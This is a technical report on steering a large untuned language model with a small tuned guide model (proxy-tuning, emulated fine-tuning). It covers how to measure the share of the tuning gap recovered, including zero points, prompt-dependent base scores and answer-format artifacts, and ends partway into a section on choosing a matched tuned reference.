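# Measuring how much of the tuning gap a small guide model recovers for a large base model

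## How a small tuned model steers a large untuned one

A language model is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, defines tuning, or fine-tuning, as continuing the training from the pretrained parameters on different and typically much smaller data. The developer may tune on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a checker finds correct. A model that has only been pretrained has a good deal of knowledge but answers questions unreliably, and tuning makes that knowledge usable.

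Tuning a large model takes a lot of hardware, and outsiders cannot do it if the owner keeps the weights private. Since 2021, researchers have worked around both problems by tuning a small model instead and using the change in its predictions to correct the large model's predictions as the large model generates text. The large model's weights stay the same. If the method works, the large model acts as if it had been tuned directly. Researchers usually measure success as the share of the score gap between the untuned and tuned large models that the method recovers.

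Papers use different names for these models. In this report, the *base model* is the large model, whose weights stay fixed. The *guide* is the small tuned model, and the *untuned guide* is the same small model before tuning. The *guided model* is the base model combined with the correction from the two small models.

### From text to the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

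probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a "temperature" that flattens or sharpens the distribution. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. The chosen token is added to the text, and the next step begins.

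### Adding the offset

The best-known version of the method is proxy-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models side by side and combine their logits at every token:

guided logits = base logits + guide logits − untuned-guide logits

Softmax then turns the sum into probabilities. The last two terms form the *offset*, which is how tuning changed the small model's predictions at this point in the text. All three models read the prompt and whatever the guided model has written so far.

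A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Logit, first token | Logit, second token | Probability of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Untuned guide | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Guide | 0.5 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Offset | −0.5 | +1.5 | |
| Guided model | 1.5 | 2.5 | 73% |

The base model gives the first token a higher probability than the second. Tuning lowered the small model's logit for the first token by 0.5 and raised its logit for the second by 1.5. Adding these changes to the base model's logits raises the second token's probability from 27% to 73%, so greedy decoding now picks it. The small tuned model gives the second token a higher probability on its own (88%), because the guided model's logits still include the base model's, which favour the first token.

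Since softmax exponentiates the logits, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

guided probability ∝ base probability × (guide probability / untuned-guide probability)

In the toy example, tuning multiplied the small model's probability for the first token by 0.24 and for the second by 1.76. Proxy-tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities by the same two factors, then rescales them to add up to one. Some papers multiply the offset by a *guidance strength* α, which raises each factor to the power α. Plain proxy-tuning uses α = 1.

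The effect can be large on real text. One school arithmetic problem asks how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Llama 2 13B, a pretrained model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, answered "$16" and stopped. With the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as guide, it worked through the subtractions and correctly answered $18. The offset can also raise the probability of tokens that the base model would hardly ever produce. When Liu and colleagues tuned a guide on arithmetic solutions that all mark the final answer with four hash signs, more than 99.7% of the guided model's solutions used the marker, although only the guide had trained on that format.

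Liu and colleagues point out that the three terms can also be grouped as the guide's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small pretrained models. In this reading, the method starts from the small tuned model instead of the large untuned one, and improves it by adding the benefits of larger pretraining.

### The same rule from reward maximization

So far the rule is a plausible piece of arithmetic. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, gave it a derivation, under the name emulated fine-tuning. They start from a standard description of tuning as reinforcement learning with a brake. Fix a prompt, and let U(y) be the probability that the untuned model gives to a complete reply y. Tuning looks for a new distribution T that earns a high reward r(y) without moving far from U:

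maximize over T: (average of r(y) under T) − β × KL(T‖U)

KL(T‖U), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(T(y)/U(y)) under T. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

T(y) = U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of U(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this candidate solution T₀ and substitute it into the objective. For any T, the objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(T‖T₀). The first term does not depend on T, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when T is T₀.

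Taking logarithms turns the solution around and gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β × log(T(y)/U(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it does not affect which reply is better. The remaining term is the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as an *implicit reward*. However the developer tuned the model, the result is the same as maximizing this reward under the KL penalty, even if the developer tuned it on examples and never used a reward.

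Emulated fine-tuning then takes the implicit reward from the small pair and applies it to the large model. Let B(y) be the base model's probability for the reply, G(y) the guide's and U(y) the untuned guide's. Maximizing the small pair's reward while staying close to the base model gives

guided(y) ∝ B(y) × G(y) / U(y)

which is the proxy-tuning rule for whole replies in place of single tokens. The guidance strength has a meaning here too. An α above 1 corresponds to a cheaper KL penalty for the large model than for the small one, and an α below 1 to a dearer one.

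Mitchell and colleagues illustrate what each model contributes with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model puts its probability on cities but does not favour the correct one. Its untuned version spreads probability over both cities and the year of birth. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the untuned model's therefore gives a ratio that favours places over years but carries little information about which place is correct. The large base model favours the correct city over other cities, but also puts probability on words that do not answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

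Any pair of models has a log-ratio, and therefore an implicit reward. But the derivation does not guarantee that the large model, if tuned on the same data, would have ended up with the reward that the small pair implies.

### Two approximations

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that the tuned large model's logits equal the base model's logits plus the difference between the two, which is true by definition. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces how changed weights shift the logits and so change the probabilities, and notes that adding this shift to the original logits recovers the tuned distribution exactly. But finding the true shift requires tuning the large model, which the method is meant to avoid. The method therefore substitutes the small model's shift, which is the more serious of its two approximations.

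In *RAST*, a method for transferring reasoning ability, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the changes from reinforcement learning hardly depend on model size, so a small model's changes could stand in for a large one's. They fed solutions written by models tuned with reinforcement learning, token by token, to the untuned versions and counted how often the untuned model's top choice matched the tuned model's token. It matched 96.0% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 95.6% at 14 billion and 95.2% at 32 billion. This kind of tuning evidently leaves most token choices unchanged at every size, and many of the exceptions are words that start a check or a change of approach.

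This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because each comparison is between a model and its own earlier version. Two models could each change 5% of their tokens but not the same ones. The paper's own results also suggest that the offset depends on model size. On AMC, a set of competition problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter guide and 65.2% with a 14-billion-parameter guide.

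The other approximation is in the normalization. The derivation normalizes by a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ replies of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalize over the vocabulary at each token, as does proxy-tuning. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the per-token version a local product of experts and the whole-reply version a global one. The two are generally different distributions.

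An invented example shows how normalizing over whole replies differs from normalizing at each token. Suppose a reply has two tokens, and all three models give A and B equal probability as the first. After B, tuning has changed nothing. After A, the base model gives 90% to token x and 10% to y, the untuned guide gives 50% to each, and the tuned guide gives 90% to x and 10% to y. The tuning ratios are then 1.8 for x and 0.2 for y. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these ratios gives a total of 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 after A, compared with 1 after B. Normalizing over whole replies therefore begins 1.64 / 2.64, or 62%, of replies with A. Normalizing at each token leaves A at 50%, because the per-token rule cannot take into account, when it picks a token, that one opening leads to better continuations than another.

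If the base model and the untuned guide were the same model, the products would add up to 1 at every step and the two versions would be identical. The error therefore comes from the difference in size between the models, as does the error in the offset.

Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce the error from per-token normalization. The program writes several partial texts in parallel, reweights them after each token, and occasionally drops weak ones and copies strong ones. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this to combinations of language models. It is less clear whether the benefit justifies the extra computation. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports an experiment in which a correction of this kind mostly changed the surface form of answers and did little for task performance. That experiment multiplied a single model's predictions under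 several lines of reasoning and used no small guide, so it supports per-token normalization for guided models only by analogy.

### One vocabulary for all three models

Adding logits entry by entry works only if entry number 500, for example, refers to the same token in all three models. The guide can come from a different family than the base model, but it must use the same vocabulary. Models released together usually meet this requirement, but it rules out most combinations of models from different developers unless someone translates between the vocabularies.

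One way to steer a large model with a guide that uses a different vocabulary is to match their tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) match each token to the one in the other vocabulary that differs from it by the fewest edits. The match is approximate, but it is made once, in advance, so it requires no extra computation while the model is writing. A guide built on Alibaba's Qwen improved large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG by up to 25.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

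Hayase and colleagues convert each model into one that predicts the next byte instead of the next token, by adding up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that continue the text with that byte. The three models then share a vocabulary, because all text is made up of the same 256 possible bytes. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter guide from the OLMo 2 family raised its accuracy on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the guide alone scored 51.9%. Generation is slower, because a token usually spans several bytes and the models now have to produce them one at a time.

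*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a shared vocabulary. It leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged and samples several candidate continuations from it, each a few tokens long. The small pair scores each candidate by the log-ratio of the tuned guide's probability to the untuned guide's, the same implicit reward as before, and the program keeps the best candidate and continues from there. Because the small models only score finished pieces of text, the program can convert each candidate to text and retokenize it with the small models' vocabulary. The method also works with commercial models that return text but no logits.

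### From detoxification to reasoning

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, May 2021) published the equation as a way to control the tone of generated text, before it was used as a substitute for tuning. Both of its small models were tuned, an "expert" on harmless online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, so the difference between them represented toxicity rather than the effect of tuning as such. Steering GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with α = 2 lowered the worst toxicity score per prompt, averaged over prompts, from 0.527 to 0.314 when the steering models were the same size as the base model, and to 0.302 when they had 124 million parameters. The smaller steering models therefore worked at least as well by this measure, though at some cost in fluency.

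Emulated fine-tuning followed in October 2023. Mitchell and colleagues subtracted the untuned version of the guide from the tuned one, so that the offset represented the effect of tuning. They mainly wanted to find out what a model gains from pretraining and what it gains from tuning. From experiments with the Llama and Falcon families, they concluded that larger-scale pretraining mostly improves factual accuracy, while larger-scale tuning mostly improves helpfulness. Proxy-tuning, published in January 2024, tested how close the guided model gets to direct tuning on established benchmarks. Its instruction-following experiments used greedy decoding, whereas Mitchell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Weak-to-strong search appeared in May 2024. Most of this work used Llama 2 and GPT-2, which are now of historical interest.

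From 2025, interest shifted to reasoning, meaning long written solutions in which the model checks itself and backtracks. *RAST* appeared in June 2025 and took its offsets from small Qwen 2.5 models after reinforcement learning. The first version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* followed a month later. In a later version, Zhang and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter guide raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks by 21.5% in relative terms. Reasoning was a harder test than tone or style because offsets applied one token at a time had to sustain a line of argument over thousands of tokens.

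Related methods from 2026 use the same arithmetic. *OGLS-SD* applies the three-term rule during training. The offset is a teacher model's logits given correct solutions minus its logits given incorrect ones, and the steered logits guide the model being trained. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* uses no guide model and estimates from the large model itself how a training step would have shifted its logits.

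### The tuning gap and the recovery fraction

To judge any of these methods, one needs a score for the base model, one for the guided model, and one for the large model after direct tuning. That last model is the *tuned reference*. Two definitions follow:

tuning gap = tuned reference's score − base model's score

recovery fraction = (guided model's score − base model's score) / tuning gap

Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, the tuned reference 80 and the guided model 70. The tuning gap is 40 points and steering recovers 30 of them, so the recovery fraction is 75%. The fraction is negative if the guided model does worse than the base model, and exceeds 100% if it beats the tuned reference. The formula also works for scores where lower is better, such as the share of toxic replies, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

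Liu and colleagues call this ratio the "gap closed" and report averages of 91.1% for Llama 2 13B and 88.1% for Llama 2 70B, both with a 7-billion-parameter guide. Ouyang and colleagues call it the "recovery rate". On the MATH500 benchmark, their 32-billion-parameter base model scored 68.6, the guided model 80.7 and the tuned reference 81.3, a recovery rate of 95.3%. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, the guided model scored higher than the reference, so the rate was 104.8%. The percentages in the emulated fine-tuning paper measure something different, because Mitchell and colleagues count the guide's own score as 0%.

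## Choosing and measuring the zero point

Liu and colleagues count the base model's score as 0%, while Mitchell and colleagues count the guide's score as 0%. Depending on this choice, the same result can be 97% or 70%. The base model's score is also a problematic zero point because it depends heavily on the prompt.

### One experiment, two zero points

Counting from the guide gives the *guide-zero fraction*:

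guide-zero fraction = (guided model's score − guide's score) / (tuned reference's score − guide's score)

A third number keeps the base model at 0% and puts the guide in the guided model's place:

guide-alone fraction = (guide's score − base model's score) / tuning gap

The *guide-alone fraction* is the recovery one would get by leaving the large model switched off and using the small tuned one by itself.

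The main instruction-following experiment in the proxy-tuning paper provides all the scores these formulas need. The base model is Llama 2 70B, the guide is the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the tuned reference is the 70-billion-parameter chat version. Liu and colleagues ran four benchmarks, one of them in two forms:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compares each reply with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
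- GSM, the school arithmetic benchmark also known as GSM8K, has 1,319 test problems.
- ToxiGen shows the model a list of hateful sentences about one of 14 demographic groups, with 200 prompts per group. The score is the share of continuations that a classifier labels toxic, so lower is better.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them built around a common misconception. In the multiple-choice form the model picks an option. In the open-ended form it writes an answer, and two classifiers judge whether the answer is both true and informative.

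The scores below come from the paper. The fractions are recomputed from them.

| Test | Base model | Guide | Guided model | Tuned reference | Recovery fraction | Guide-alone fraction | Guide-zero fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (% won) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% | 70% |
| GSM (% correct) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | undefined |
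| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% | meaningless |
| Mean | | | | | 87% | 76% | none |

On GSM, for example, direct tuning raises the large model from 9.6% to 51.8%, a gap of 42.2 points. Steering raises it to 32.0%, a gain of 22.4 points, or 53% of the gap. If the zero point is instead the guide's score of 23.0%, the gap is 28.8 points and steering covers 9.0 of them, or 31%.

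The recomputed mean of 87% is slightly below the 88.1% that Liu and colleagues report. Rounding in the published scores can account for only about 0.3 points of the difference, but this discrepancy does not affect the comparison. The spread between tests matters more, because the plain mean combines near-complete recovery on AlpacaFarm with recovery of about half the gap on arithmetic, and the 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA raises it.

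The guide-zero fraction fails on two of the five tests. On ToxiGen, the guide and the reference both score 0.0%, so the formula divides zero by zero. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the guide beats the reference by 1.7 points. The guided model beats both, scoring 3.8 points above the guide, but the formula divides 3.8 by −1.7 and gives −224%. The fraction makes sense only where the tuned reference is clearly better than the guide, which is often not the case for style and safety because small tuned models already do well on them.

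### What the guide would have achieved alone

The recovery fraction suits someone who has a large base model, cannot tune it, and wants to know how much of the benefit of tuning they would get from steering. The guide-zero fraction is better for someone who already has a small tuned model and wants to know whether it is worth running a large model next to it, which in this experiment raises the number of parameters used per token from 7 billion to 84 billion. On arithmetic and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the guide-zero fraction is less than a third.

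A little algebra connects the three numbers:

recovery fraction = guide-alone fraction + (1 − guide-alone fraction) × guide-zero fraction

On AlpacaFarm, the recovery fraction is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.70 = 0.97. If the large model had contributed nothing and the guided model had only matched the guide, the fraction would still have been 0.91. A high recovery fraction can therefore mean that steering works well, or only that the guide does well on the test and the large model contributes little.

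This is why the guide-alone fraction belongs beside the headline recovery fraction. Averaged over the five tests, the guide alone would recover 76% of the gap and the guided model recovers 87%, so the large model adds 11 points. Liu and colleagues do report the guide's scores and note that the guided model beats the guide almost everywhere. But their abstract gives the 88% figure without the guide-alone fraction, and readers could easily attribute all of it to combining the models. The guide-alone fraction is also more robust than the guide-zero fraction, since it has the same denominator as the recovery fraction and is therefore defined whenever that is. On open-ended TruthfulQA, a recovery fraction of 121% beside a guide-alone fraction of 107% is easy to interpret, but a guide-zero fraction of −224% is not.

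With either zero point, the fraction can be positive even when one of the models would score higher alone. If the guided model scores above the base model but below the guide, the recovery fraction is positive, although the guide would do better without the large model. This happened in most of Liu and colleagues' programming tests. If the guided model scores above the guide but below the base model, the guide-zero fraction is positive, although the base model would do better without the guide. Reporting all four scores reveals either problem.

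### Emulated fine-tuning and its 70%

Mitchell and colleagues had a good reason to use the guide's score as the zero point. To separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, they needed to start from a model in which both were small. Starting from the guide also let them avoid scoring an untuned model. They note that pretrained models typically need careful prompting to perform a task, and that the choice of prompt seriously complicates measuring what such a model can do.

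The experiments used three model families. The Llama 2 models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. Both families included the developer's own tuned versions. The third family used first-generation Llama base models of 7 and 65 billion parameters. Its tuned models were versions of Vicuna, which is Llama tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna was available only up to 33 billion parameters, so the large tuned model in this family was about half the size of the large base model.

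For each family they compared four systems. The small and large tuned models set the 0% and 100% marks. The other two were the guided model, which they call up-scaled, and the small base model with the large pair's offset added, which they call down-scaled. Nobody would use down-scaling in practice, because it requires the large tuned model that steering is supposed to replace. It is useful as an experiment because it combines small-scale pretraining with large-scale tuning.

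All the systems answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, which includes everyday requests such as film recommendations, and 256 from ELI5, a set of questions about science, history and daily life from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 scored factuality by counting the factual errors in each reply, and helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

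Averaged over families and datasets, the guided model obtained nearly 70% of the factuality gain from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. It gained less in helpfulness. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. These results are the basis for crediting factuality to pretraining and helpfulness to tuning.

The Llama 2 scores in the proxy-tuning experiment do not follow the same pattern closely. AlpacaFarm, the test closest to helpfulness, has the highest of the three available guide-zero fractions, 70%, and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which is about facts, has the lowest. But the AlpacaFarm figure is based on a difference of only 7.9 points between guide and reference, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to misconceptions more than breadth of knowledge. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence against the split between factuality and helpfulness, but it does suggest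 that these categories are too broad to predict the recovery on a given benchmark.

The judge is another source of doubt. Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 and paid human annotators check 100 ELI5 replies from a Falcon model for any factual error. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 61% of the time, which is low for a yes-or-no question. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. This supports their view that GPT-4 was the better fact-checker, but also shows that both made mistakes.

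This 70% is a guide-zero fraction, so it is not directly comparable to the 88% recovery fraction from proxy-tuning. It cannot be converted into a recovery fraction because the four systems did not include the untuned large model. For example, if the guide alone had recovered 76% of the gap, the mean in the proxy-tuning experiment, a guide-zero fraction of 70% would correspond to a recovery fraction of 93%.

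*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a better-known measure of the same form, called "performance gap recovered". In its experiments, a large model is trained on labels from a small model. The measure counts the small supervisor as 0% and the large model trained on correct labels as 100%. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. This figure describes a training method that changes the large model's weights, so it is not a benchmark for steering. The measure can hide the second of the failures above. On chess puzzles, some large models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without that training, even though the trained models nearly always beat their supervisors.

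Recent papers still use both conventions, so a percentage is ambiguous unless its zero point is stated. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets zero at the supervisor's performance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sets it at the base model's performance. In its test, a 4-billion-parameter model writes the text, and a version of that model tuned by reinforcement learning supplies the token only where the two prefer different ones, at about 4% of positions.

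### The base score depends on the prompt

Using the base model's score as the zero point answers the question most users of steering have, but a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions is hard to score fairly, as the 9.6% on GSM shows.

Liu and colleagues gave the base model a one-line instruction, the problem and the word "Answer:", but no solved examples. They let it write up to 512 tokens, set no stop sequence (text that ends the output when the model produces it), and took the last number in the output as the answer. A pretrained model can fail this test without being bad at arithmetic. It may state a number without working it out, as the 13-billion-parameter model did with the duck eggs. It may also give the right answer and then run on into other text, so the last number has nothing to do with the problem. Sample outputs from the 13-billion-parameter base model on two of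 the other benchmarks repeat one line until the context is full.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same 70-billion-parameter model scored 56.8% on GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt. That is almost six times the zero-shot score (the score without examples) and 5.0 points above the tuned reference. The examples are the most likely reason for the gap between the zero-shot and eight-example scores, but they may not explain all of it, because Meta used its own evaluation software. They show the model that it should write out its working and where to put the answer.

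Using 56.8% as the base score makes the recovery fraction meaningless. The tuning gap becomes −5.0 points and the guided model scores 24.8 points below the base model, so the formula gives a recovery of 496%. A large loss from steering counts as high recovery because the formula assumes that the reference scores higher than the base model.

A second experiment in the proxy-tuning paper avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues tuned models specifically on GSM's training set. The guided 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.9%, and the directly tuned one scored 67.9%, the latter above Meta's few-shot figure. The recomputed recovery fraction is 76% with the zero-shot base score as the zero point and −26% with the few-shot score. Someone with the base model and eight solved problems could have done slightly better by pasting the problems into the prompt than by tuning a guide and running two extra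 models.

Much of the large GSM gap in the table above clearly arose because the base model had no examples showing what kind of answer was required. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, though, since the guided model had no examples either and might have improved with them. It also doesn't show that the few-shot score is the only legitimate zero point.

How much a wrong base score matters depends on how far the guided model falls short of the reference. The unrecovered share can be written as:

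1 − recovery fraction = (tuned reference's score − guided model's score) / tuning gap

The unrecovered share of the tuning gap is the guided model's shortfall from the reference divided by the gap, and only the gap depends on the base model's score. On AlpacaFarm the shortfall is only 2.4 points, so the recovery fraction would still be 94% even if better prompting had raised the base model from 3.7% to 50%. On GSM the shortfall is 19.8 points, and a base score of 20% would lower the recovery fraction from 53% to 38%, while a score of 30% would lower it to 9%. Where the guided model beats the reference, a higher base score pushes the fraction further above 100%. The shortfall in points is worth reporting because it does not depend on how the base model is prompted.

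### Open-ended requests

Solved examples are a natural aid for arithmetic, but it is less obvious that a prompt could replace tuning for open-ended requests. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a fixed prompt they call URIAL. The prompt contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with carefully styled answers, 1,011 tokens in all. They report that without such help, base models repeat the question, invent further questions, add background to the question, or answer in a way people do not like.

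GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored replies to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. GPT-4 judged replies to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT judged replies to 200 that invited harmful answers. Untuned Llama 2 70B, with its weights compressed to four bits each, averaged 3.33 when given only a template that marked where the question ended and the answer began. It averaged 4.62 with one example in the prompt and 4.74 with three. The chat version, compressed in the same way, averaged 4.67. If we treat the prompt as a guide, these averages give a recovery fraction of 96% with one example and 105% with three.

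These figures are similar in size to those reported for proxy-tuning on instruction-following, but they were obtained without a small model. Because the benchmarks and judges differ, they do not prove that the prompted base model would have matched the guided one on AlpacaFarm. They do show that the base model's 3.7% win rate there is a poor estimate of what it can do. As calculated above, the recovery fraction on AlpacaFarm would stay high with a better base score, but the tuning gap itself might become very small.

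The style of the examples had a large effect. Untuned Llama 2 7B rose only from 2.90 to 3.18 with plain question-and-answer pairs, but reached 4.33 with the URIAL prompt. Lin and colleagues modelled the answers in the URIAL prompt on the structured, friendly style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which a judge from the same family may well favour. However, human raters' preferences between pairs of replies agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time, so the judge's bias alone does not explain the improvement. Lin and colleagues do not recommend the prompt as a replacement for tuning in programming, mathematics or agent tasks.

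Model size also matters. Burns and colleagues found that, on seven language tasks, prompting with five examples did poorly for most model sizes but rivalled fine-tuning for the largest. A bare prompt is therefore likely to understate what large base models can do more than it does for smaller ones, and large models are the ones people want to guide.

In the TruthfulQA experiment, Liu and colleagues gave every chat model Meta's system prompt, which asks for honest answers and tells the model to explain when a question makes no sense. They note that the prompt dramatically improves the chat models' scores. The tuned guide also received it when steering, but the base model and the untuned guide did not. Part of the offset on TruthfulQA therefore comes from an instruction rather than from tuning. With the same prompt, the base model might have scored above 42.3% and 53.9%, which could change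 both the 65% and the 121% in the table.

### Low base scores in recent work

Newer models still have this problem. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning reported for their models before training. They compared these with the developers' official scores and with a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested correctly. One of the seven had reported that rewarding a model at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. The essay's explanation is that such training may mostly teach the model to cope with the test format, which better prompts and settings would achieve without training.

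*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect directly. The study tested released pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Evaluation programs usually search a model's text for its answer, and several look first or only for a box, the typesetting command that frames a final answer. A base model tends to write "The correct answer is B", while the tuned model puts the B in a box. If B is correct, a program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the tuned model right.

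Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from tuning was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's program. These averages cover the 46 comparisons in which a public program reported a clear gain and Lyu's program could read enough of both models' answers. In these comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, 77% when other language models read the replies instead of Lyu's program, and 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero reported gain.

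Format matters for recovery fractions because an offset transfers it easily. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, nearly all of the guided model's solutions had the guide's answer marker. If a guided model started boxing its answers but got no more of them right, it would still have a recovery fraction of about 82% on a tuning gap like the one Lyu measured.

The effect varies by pair and benchmark. Lyu found almost no format gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked. On free-form mathematics, both models in the smaller pairs boxed nearly all their answers, so the programs could miss little. The size of the error therefore has to be checked for each pair and each benchmark, which takes little work because it only requires a second reading of existing outputs.

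### Same prompt or best prompt

One of two defensible ways to prompt the base model is to give it the same prompt as the tuned model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) does this for models tuned by reinforcement learning, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in weights. But the prompt is often the one used in tuning, so it is familiar only to the tuned model. Giving both models a few-shot prompt favors the base model instead. Liu and colleagues avoided examples because the Llama 2 chat models handled them badly and tended to answer every question in the prompt.

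The second is to give each model the prompt that suits it best. Chandak and colleagues regard few-shot prompting as a free baseline that any tuned model should beat. Liu and colleagues object that carefully built prompts tend to be long, require extra computation and use up room in the context. This objection was fair for models that could read only 4,000 tokens, but it is weak when the alternative is a method that runs three models at once. Lin and colleagues add that software can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result for every request.

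Using the same prompt is better for studying what tuning changed in a model. But a paper claiming that steering is a useful substitute for tuning should give the base model its best prompt, because a user who could set up a guide could also set up a prompt. Most papers on steering make this practical claim, so the best-prompt score should be the default zero point, with the bare-prompt score reported next to it.

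### A procedure for a fair base score

1. Set aside some questions for choosing prompts and settings, and do not use them in the final test. Picking the best of several prompts on the test questions themselves would make the base score too high.

2. Try at least three prompts on the base model: the bare question, a template that marks where the answer begins and ends, and a prompt with solved examples. For arithmetic and code the examples should include the working. For open-ended requests they should show the kind of reply that people want. Keep the prompt that does best on the questions set aside.

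3. Make the same effort for the guided model and the tuned reference. Each of the three models inside the guided model can have its own prompt, but if the guide gets a system prompt, test the base model with that text too.

4. Stop the base model when it has finished answering. Set a stop sequence, or cut the output where it begins a new question, and read the answer from what remains. Give all models the same limit on length and use the sampling temperature their developers recommend.

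5. Score all outputs with one program that accepts a clearly stated answer wherever it stands, and count a missing answer as wrong. Record how often the program finds an answer for each model. Lyu used a comparison only if the program could read at least half of each model's outputs and the two rates were within 20 points of each other, which is a sensible minimum. Then score the outputs again with the benchmark's usual program, and if the two tuning gaps differ much, print both.

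6. Compare the base score with the developer's published figure. A difference like the one between 9.6% and 56.8% needs an explanation before anyone computes a fraction from it.

7. Check that the tuned reference beats the base model by a clear margin. If it does not, there is no gap to recover on that test, and the plain scores are the result. If it does, give the recovery fraction with the guide-alone fraction beside it, name the prompts, and release the outputs so that others can score them again.

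## Choosing a fair tuned reference

Papers on steering often use a tuned model released by its developer as the reference, whose score counts as 100% recovery. This model may differ from the guide in its training data, its training method or the effort put into tuning it. The recovery fraction then reflects those differences as well as the effect of steering.

The reference's score affects the recovery fraction only through the tuning gap. If the base model scores 40, the guided model scores 50 and a properly tuned large model would score 60, the recovery fraction is 50%. If the available reference was poorly trained and scores only 55, the fraction for the same guided model rises to 67%. The tuning gap is then a quarter too small, which makes the fraction a third too large regardless of how well the steering works.

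### The matched-reference test

The fraction is meant to show how much of the effect of tuning a small model can pass on to a large one. The right comparison is therefore the model that would exist if the guide's developers had tuned the base model instead. Such a *matched reference* meets four conditions:

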